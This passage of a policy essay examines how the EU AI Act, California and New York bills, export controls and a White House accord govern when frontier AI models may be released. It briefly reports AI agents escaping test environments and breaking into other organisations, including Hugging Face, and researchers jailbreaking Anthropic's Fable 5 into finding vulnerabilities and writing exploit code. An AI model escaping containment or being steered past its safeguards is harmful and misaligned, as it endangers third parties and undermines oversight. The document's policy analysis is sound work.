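The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills part of this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They have to define measurable levels of risk, leave a safety margin, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

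A European release condition is formally binding, but the company still proposes the threshold. Unlike in California, a regulator can reject it. If the imagined company decided that a filter with two known holes was acceptable, the Commission could conclude that it was wrong and demand a better filter, whereas California's Attorney General could only ask whether the company had followed its own document. But the Commission has to intervene, because a provider that has sent in its report does not have to wait for approval.

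### The ban on unreasonable risk

California's legislature tried to set a standard for releases with SB 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It also prohibited the developer from using such a model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Staff could not have used the model to write the company's code, for example, so the bill restricted much of the internal use that conditions on public release don't cover.

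The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

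Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to basic uses of large models and was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He did not discuss the ban on unreasonable risk.

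A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them and puts its main duties on companies with high revenue, so his objection to size as a criterion cannot fully explain the veto. Perhaps he minded it less when the duties were lighter. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases or provide for injunctions against them. In the bill's findings, the legislature mentions that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative clause makes that a condition of release.

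New York's bill kept its ban for longer. As introduced in March 2025, the RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It allowed injunctions and penalties of up to 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations. The version the legislature passed in June set fixed maximum penalties instead but kept the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December, having already agreed with legislators to change it.

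The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that omits the ban. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the ban may have been in force for eight days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final act also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, and has lower fines.

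Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was describing the bill as a whole, though its ban on "unreasonable risk" is an obvious target for that complaint. The simplest explanation for the ban's absence from the final law is that New York copied California, whose law had no such ban. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that Hochul and legislative leaders used the Californian law as their framework. Illinois then passed a law that followed the same pattern, also without the ban.

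The complaint about specificity is partly fair. A developer could not have known in advance how a court would read "unreasonable", and the answer might have depended on whether costs count. But people and companies already have a general duty to take reasonable care, which courts have made more specific case by case. Cases usually begin with an injury, though, and a ruling that followed a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Regulators could have supplied the details sooner, and SB 1047 would have required a state agency to issue guidance every year.

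Without the ban, none of the three state acts gives officials a way to challenge a dangerous release that the company's own framework permits.

### Enforcing a company's own promise

Suppose the imagined company were large enough to be covered by SB 53, published its rule about the filter, and released the model on Thursday anyway. Critics could complain even without the law, but under it an employee who works on safety could report the breach to the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. The Attorney General could then sue, and a judge, rather than the chief executive, would decide what "reliably" meant and whether the filter had failed. If the company had told the public it was following its framework, that statement could be a separate violation unless the company had made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

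This changes who makes the final decision, but a company can regain some control through how it words its commitments. A court applying the words "if we determine" in Anthropic's threshold for automated research might ask only whether Anthropic had made the determination, and it would have little to enforce if Anthropic had not. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be almost as hard to enforce. The company with the precise rule about testers takes on more legal risk than a rival with a vaguer rule, even if it has the better filter.

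SB 1047 required developers to state their requirements in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them, and New York's RAISE Act as introduced had a similar clause. The later SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as thresholds and safeguards. The amended RAISE Act is a little stricter than SB 53 because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle these matters.

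xAI removed its two numerical limits in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. That is what one would expect if the law rewarded vagueness, but companies have other reasons to dislike numbers, and there is no direct evidence that the law was the cause. OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance raises a related problem. If a company keeps its more ambitious promises in another document, a court may have to decide whether the duty to comply covers that document too.

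A company can still weaken its rule on the morning of a release. All three states require the company to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the explanation could come up to a month after the launch. The company would have to publish its report on the model by the time of release, and could not mislead people in it. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a waiting period before a weaker rule takes effect.

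### What a fine costs

The maximum fine under SB 53 is small for the companies it covers. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the least that counts as large, takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). At that rate the various maximums compare as follows:

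| Penalty | Amount | Time in which OpenAI takes in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | About 11 minutes |
| A later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 32 minutes |
| SB 1047, first violation, for a model that cost $1 billion to train | $100 million | About 18 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

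An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Even that would be less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue.

If the imagined company would lose $10 million by waiting a month to fix its filter, a $1 million fine would not make waiting cheaper, even if the company were sure to be fined. If it had only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make waiting cheaper. The Attorney General might be able to count several violations, perhaps one for the release and others for misleading statements, but would need dozens to reach that sum.

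However, a large company probably worries less about the fine than about its reputation. A lawsuit could expose internal messages about the filter, and the company could lose customers, staff and the confidence of investors if it were found to have broken its own safety rules. These losses are greatest for a company that has built its reputation on safety. The size of the fine matters more for a company that never claimed to be careful, because it has less reputation to lose.

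### The suit under California's unfair-practices law

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

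California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court can order a company to stop them, a remedy that SB 53 lacks. Both officials and private parties can seek such an order, but private parties must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement is a problem for people who fear a future catastrophe. However, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet it by spending its own resources to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits.

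They would then have to show that developing frontier models is unfair. Courts have used several tests for unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is serious, since the companies can hardly dismiss their own leaders as alarmists. But a warning about what future systems might do is weaker evidence about any particular model, and the companies can point to their more than a billion users.

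The companies can also cite SB 53. California's courts will not use the unfair-practices law to forbid conduct that the legislature has decided to permit, and the state considered banning dangerous releases in 2024 but ended up with a transparency law. The nonprofits can reply that, under SB 53, its duties do not "relieve any party from any duties" that other laws impose. The nonprofits' argument seems stronger, because requiring a report on each release does not authorise every release.

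Even a sympathetic judge would find it hard to order the companies to stop, because the order would need terms on which they could start again. The court would have to write a release condition for the whole industry without a regulator's staff or a statute that sets the standard. Judges may be reluctant to do that, which is a good reason to expect the broad version of the claim to fail.

A narrower claim could have a better chance. The law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets courts act on breaches of other statutes. Releasing a model in breach of the developer's own framework would violate SB 53, so the Attorney General might be able to seek a court order against the release. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General but does not expressly rule out orders under other laws. If the courts accepted this argument, they could block a launch that broke the company's published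 commitments, which the $1 million fine cannot do.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission is also testing how far its law reaches into what laboratories do before release. By mid-October 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

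Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, The Next Web reports. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A model that escapes from an isolated environment and breaks into a stranger's database does not fit that definition very well.

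The Commission also has a textual argument, because the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before launch were exempt. The two provisions may be compatible if the exemption protects models that never reach the market, while a provider that releases a model is also responsible for how it was developed. The Commission's guidelines support this reading because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

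The test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption fits that part of the test poorly, though it fits the unreleased model much better. The break-in happened in July, some weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the Commission may find it easier to act on how the companies contain their models now than on the break-in itself.

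If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Act would apply to a model from the day it went on sale but not to earlier tests, even if the model harmed someone during one. American drug law covers testing too. A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and it may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects.

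## Government review without a licensing law

American law has no licensing procedure for AI models, and no act of Congress requires developers to show a model to officials before selling it. In June 2026, however, federal officials used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited its newest model to about 20 customers at their request.

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order gave three departments 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the order relies on companies to volunteer, and Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation.

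The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. It does not cover biological weapons, the subject of the imagined company's rule. The order lets officials set the level above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting White House advisers and other officials.

A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day period therefore ends with the first limited release, and the public launch may come much later.

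The benchmark is only a capability threshold. The order does not describe an unacceptable result or specify what officials should do if they find one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may define "covered" narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

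The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September CBS News found that it was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say that one had taken place. The White House does not appear to have published it by early December.

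Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI released the model that month. Outsiders cannot tell how well Astra did in the review, or what would have happened if it had done badly.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had strong ones and was for everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defending software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the release of both to Tuesday 9 June. (Some accounts give 12 June, which is when the government intervened.)

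Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans.

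Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. A worldwide restriction on access by foreigners was unprecedented.

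The legal basis looks weak. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, one of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The letter covered foreigners from every country and included no explanation of what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

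A larger doubt is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The export rules treat releasing a technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and had written that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

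The department's best reply is that a rival could train a copy of the model on its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a program in machine-readable form as a release, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Anthropic complied anyway, which is understandable because it had 90 minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties if it decided wrongly.

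Lutnick did not give details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out what test it had failed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. This came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

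If the test was whether anyone could get past the filter at all, Fable failed, but so would every other available model. Anthropic warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. If the test was marginal risk, Fable passed by Anthropic's evidence, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The government may also have worried that the trick would give access to Mythos's full hacking ability, though nobody had shown that it would. Commerce does not appear to have published which of these it had in mind.

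Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own filter, although Spencer Fane notes that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Officials also had reason to be careful, because three days after the launch they could not be sure that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow, and Anthropic had described its first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. These concerns could justify a short halt, but not the failure to tell the company what would end it.

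Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It said it still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reported that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the finding supports Anthropic's complaint as much as it supports the new classifier.

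In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane observes that the letter contains no criteria for bringing it back and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Fable's place on the market now depends on these commitments, but their exact terms are not public.

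### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI announced its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, the company first gave access to a small group of trusted partners.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Next Web (2026) reports that the government approved each of about 20 partners by name. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also report that the government had to clear customers before they could use it. Both versions may be true, since submitting the list for approval would also have meant sharing it.

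Neither side cited a law requiring any of this. The June order invites companies to choose early partners together with officials, but the framework for doing so did not exist yet. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it helped the administration develop that framework, and said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

The criterion is as unclear as it was for Fable. Sol was below the Critical level in cybersecurity by OpenAI's own test. It found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. On one hacking benchmark, though, it was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. Officials who worried about Mythos also had reason to worry about Sol, but they did not disclose what they were testing for or what result would satisfy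 them.

OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release, according to Quartz (2026). The limited preview had lasted 13 days. Later that month, versions of the same model without guardrails took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which a decision about which customers could use the model could not have prevented.

### The White House accord

After a summer of such accidents, Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch. On 29 September he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

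| Layer | Who does the work | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company's technical staff | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure models do not hack into systems unexpectedly |
| Internal checks | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes faults |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
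| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes faults |

None of these layers requires a company to wait for a good report before releasing a system. If an auditor found a serious fault, the imagined company could still launch the next day while promising to fix it. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document also imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. The document doesn't specify what auditors have to test, either.

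Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution. But under the accord each company appoints its own checkers. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that Trump also predicted the companies would be "policing each other", though no layer of the accord gives one company any say over another. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

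A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the possibility of the Federal Trade Commission punishing companies that break their public commitments. Enforcement would be easiest for a promise with a date, but the original accord did not include any dates.

In October, Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton leads the task force, and the trade commission's chairman is a member. It met the signatories of the AI accord on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for their controls by the end of the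 year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

Outsiders will find it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than to judge a minimum standard that the company wrote for itself. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. OpenAI may have already met the first deadline through its November agreements with METR and three other organisations.

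### When a request is hard to refuse

The legal force of these four measures is a poor guide to how much they changed:

| Measure | Legal force | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | None; developers volunteer | OpenAI submitted Astra, with unknown results |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic | A licence requirement with criminal penalties, on doubtful authority | Two models went offline for everyone |
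| Request about GPT-5.6 Sol | None that either side cited | About 20 customers had the model for 13 days before the public did |
| White House accord | None, except perhaps through consumer law | Companies promised to hire auditors; no release has to wait |

The request to OpenAI had no more legal force than the accord, yet it delayed a major product. OpenAI announced the limited preview two weeks after Anthropic received its letter. There is no evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI with the same treatment, and no threat was needed. The company had just seen a competitor lose a product within hours, and it wrote that it was cooperating because this seemed the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

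Suppose officials ask the imagined company to hold its model back for two weeks, which would cost it $10 million. If it refuses, Commerce may send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the resulting shutdown would cost it $200 million in lost sales and customers. The company does better by agreeing if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 5 percentage points (10/200). Its executives can do this calculation even if officials never mention export controls.

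A good legal case does not help the company much, because even if a court would strike down the order after a month, most of the damage would already have happened. Better identity checks might help more. A company that could reliably tell Americans from foreigners would lose only its foreign sales. If those were half the total, a shutdown would cost $100 million, and the company could refuse unless refusing raised the chance of a letter by more than 10 percentage points.

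The government therefore has the most leverage over American companies that sell access to a model worldwide and can switch it off. It has much less over a developer that has already published its model's weights, and less still over a foreign developer with no business in the United States. A voluntary review backed by export controls works as a release condition for some of the most capable models, but it doesn't cover the publication of weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

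### A test the developer cannot see

The government has good reasons to keep part of its test secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and a hacking benchmark may include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. But officials could classify the tasks and still publish the level at which a model is covered, the safeguards it then needs and what happens if it lacks them. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its own result. If it learns only that its model is covered, it still does not know how good its filter has to be.

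To contest a decision, a company also needs to know the reasons for it. Anthropic could run the Amazon tasks on other models because it obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order. If the evidence had been classified, Anthropic could only have asserted that its filter was good. But it got its models back only after building a new classifier and making promises, so outsiders cannot tell whether its rebuttal persuaded anyone.

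Companies have limited recourse in court. The June order creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law for challenging agencies, although a company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Harvard Law Review reports that a lawsuit filed on 23 June made such arguments. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

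Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June letter as further punishment. Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, possibly because of a grudge or because Fable was already on sale and Sol was not. A published criterion would have let people check whether officials had applied the same test to both companies.

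Other developers can learn little from the Fable case. The imagined company has two known holes in its filter, and it knows that one narrow hole once led to a shutdown. It does not know whether repairing both of its own holes would be enough, so it may well make the filter much stricter than necessary.

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a filter screens a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. A stricter version would catch 99 attacks but wrongly block 2%. It would stop four more attacks a day and block about 10,000 more harmless requests. That could be justified if each of the four attacks might shut down a hospital, but not if they only repeat what older models already allow. A company that wants to stay on the market but doesn't know which kind of attack the government cares about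 will probably block the extra 10,000 requests.

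## Deciding who should apply the condition

If the imagined company judged its own filter, it would not have to guess what officials want, but the people who promised customers a model on Thursday would also be deciding whether the filter passes. An association of AI companies, an outside evaluator licensed by the state, or a state regulator could judge it instead. Any of the four will sometimes be wrong about a filter, so the question is whose judgement the others should accept even when they disagree with it.

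### What gives a decision authority

Knowing more about a model than anyone else does not by itself give someone the right to decide whether it meets the condition for release. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that the best judge of a question has the right to decide it for other people. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent.

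John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people without a government lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a sentence. A developer that applies its own policy has power over its model and may have a known rule, but it is not an impartial judge because it is deciding its own case.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller worked out what a settled and known law requires by describing a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex decides each case without a rule, keeps his rules secret, applies them to past actions, and words them so badly that nobody understands them. His rules contradict each other or demand the impossible, he changes them too often for anyone to plan around, and he ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in even one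 of these ways had not made a legal system. Most real failures are partial. The American government's classified benchmark involves a secret rule, and Anthropic's policy was hard to plan around because it had five versions in five months.

Even if Rex corrected all eight mistakes, his subjects could still complain that they had no say in who was king. The people an AI model might harm could live anywhere, and no developer can ask each of them for consent. The nearest practical substitute is representation, where those people can vote out whoever decides on the model's release, or whoever appoints the decision-makers. If the decision goes against a company, it also needs to be told why, so that it knows what to fix, and it needs somebody else to appeal to.

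| Test | Developer | Industry body | Licensed evaluator | State regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say for those at risk | None | None | Only through the state that licenses it | Voters have one; foreigners do not |
| Published, stable rules | Often published, easily changed | If members agree on them | If the licence sets them | Usually |
| Impartial judgement | No, it profits from release | Weak, since members all want to release | Depends on who chooses and pays it | No stake in sales, but open to political pressure |
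| Stated reasons | If it chooses | Mostly to members | In a published review | The law usually requires them |
| Appeal | To the same executives or their board | Rare | To the regulator | To a court |
| Competence | Highest | High | High, if it has access | Often behind |
| Power to enforce | Over its own models only | Bad publicity or expulsion | None by itself | Fines and orders |

A developer is the most competent to apply the condition but the least impartial, while a regulator is much more impartial but much less competent. A licensed evaluator can be both competent and impartial, but its report cannot stop a release unless a regulator or a court acts on it.

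### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer's engineers have watched the model through its training and know which tests they skipped. The developer can also act quickly. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own authority, whereas a regulator would first have had to learn about the problem, obtain the data and hear the company's side. A developer is also accountable for its product, because people hurt by it can sue.

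The threat of a lawsuit works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose releasing a model now instead of next month earns the developer an extra $500 million but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker uses the model to do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the developer ought to wait. But if the company is worth only $200 billion, its expected loss is at most $200 million, so it expects to profit by releasing now. Liability makes it wait only if it is worth more than $500 billion and victims can show whose model the attacker used. Dario Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that AI companies should stay liable for harm even when they comply with safety law, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

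The same figures show the conflict of interest. The developer collects the $500 million, while most of the damage falls on people who may never have used its product and have no vote in the decision. Shareholders can vote, but they can lose only what their shares are worth.

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, makes this objection to Amodei specifically in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also observes that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already runs, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. He expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way.

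The point about advantage is weak. A company that adopts a good practice early will always gain when the law requires everyone else to adopt it, so the gain is weak evidence of whether the practice is good. Karpf's prediction about revisions has better support, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before keeping it had required any sacrifice. Karpf would rather see existing agencies use their powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could be much more aggressive with the industry.

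An industry body might watch a careless company more closely than officials would if its members expected to share the blame for an accident. American nuclear utilities set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It inspects its members' plants, and for years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's criticism had more effect after the shutdown, when it took its complaints to the utility's board and senior executives left.

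The companies that signed the White House accord have no such regulator, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that they will meet regularly to set standards.

### A regulator with the power to refuse

A state regulator is indirectly accountable to many of the people who could die in an attack. It earns nothing from a launch, and it can stop a developer that has made no voluntary commitments. Amodei makes a version of this last argument in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), where he says that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

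Opponents worry that large firms will capture the regulator. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argues in The Blaze (2026) that large companies can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations when Amodei published his first proposal in June. An exemption for small developers answers part of the objection. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would exempt a start-up until it was nearly as big as the companies it was challenging. Its proposed duties would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research.

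Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that companies would continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They think judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine reliably what a model may do in future. Exempting start-ups would not make a regulator less lenient. Publishing the regulator's reasons would help, because outside researchers could challenge a weak approval. A rule that uncertainty counts against release would also help.

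Officials may also lack the expertise to apply the condition. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, concedes that regulators often don't have the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that people tend to understand a technology's effects only when it is too late to manage them easily. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws until recently. Czerniawski notes that Amodei was research director at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. Withholding it was a false alarm, or close to one, and a regulator will raise some too, but the delay was short and did little harm. The example supports requiring evidence for a halt and ending the halt promptly, and a statute can require both. A regulator can also gain expertise by licensing evaluators, and the American government already has some of its own, since Commerce Department researchers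 tested Fable's safeguards.

A regulator's power ends roughly at the border. American officials cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou, and foreigners who might die because of an American model did not vote for the officials who approved it. A regulator can extend its reach by controlling access to a market, as the European Union does, but this does not work for weights that people download. International agreements could solve some of these problems. Czerniawski fears that they would also import foreign limits on speech, which is a good reason to confine the agreements to dangers such as biological weapons and hacking.

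The most influential objection in Washington is that China would catch up. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American review added 90 days to each generation of models and Chinese developers faced no delay, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. A review of two or three weeks that ran alongside the developer's own tests would use up much less of the lead. Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. This might work, but careful review would then depend on how well those restrictions succeed.

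Political favouritism is harder to deal with, because a regulator that can block a release can use that power to punish a critic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. This is unfair to the June essay, which asks for protection against political favouritism. Officials would also still be involved in release decisions if Congress rejected a licensing law. The advocacy group ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A statute could at least require the administration to specify those criteria.

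### Anthropic against the Pentagon

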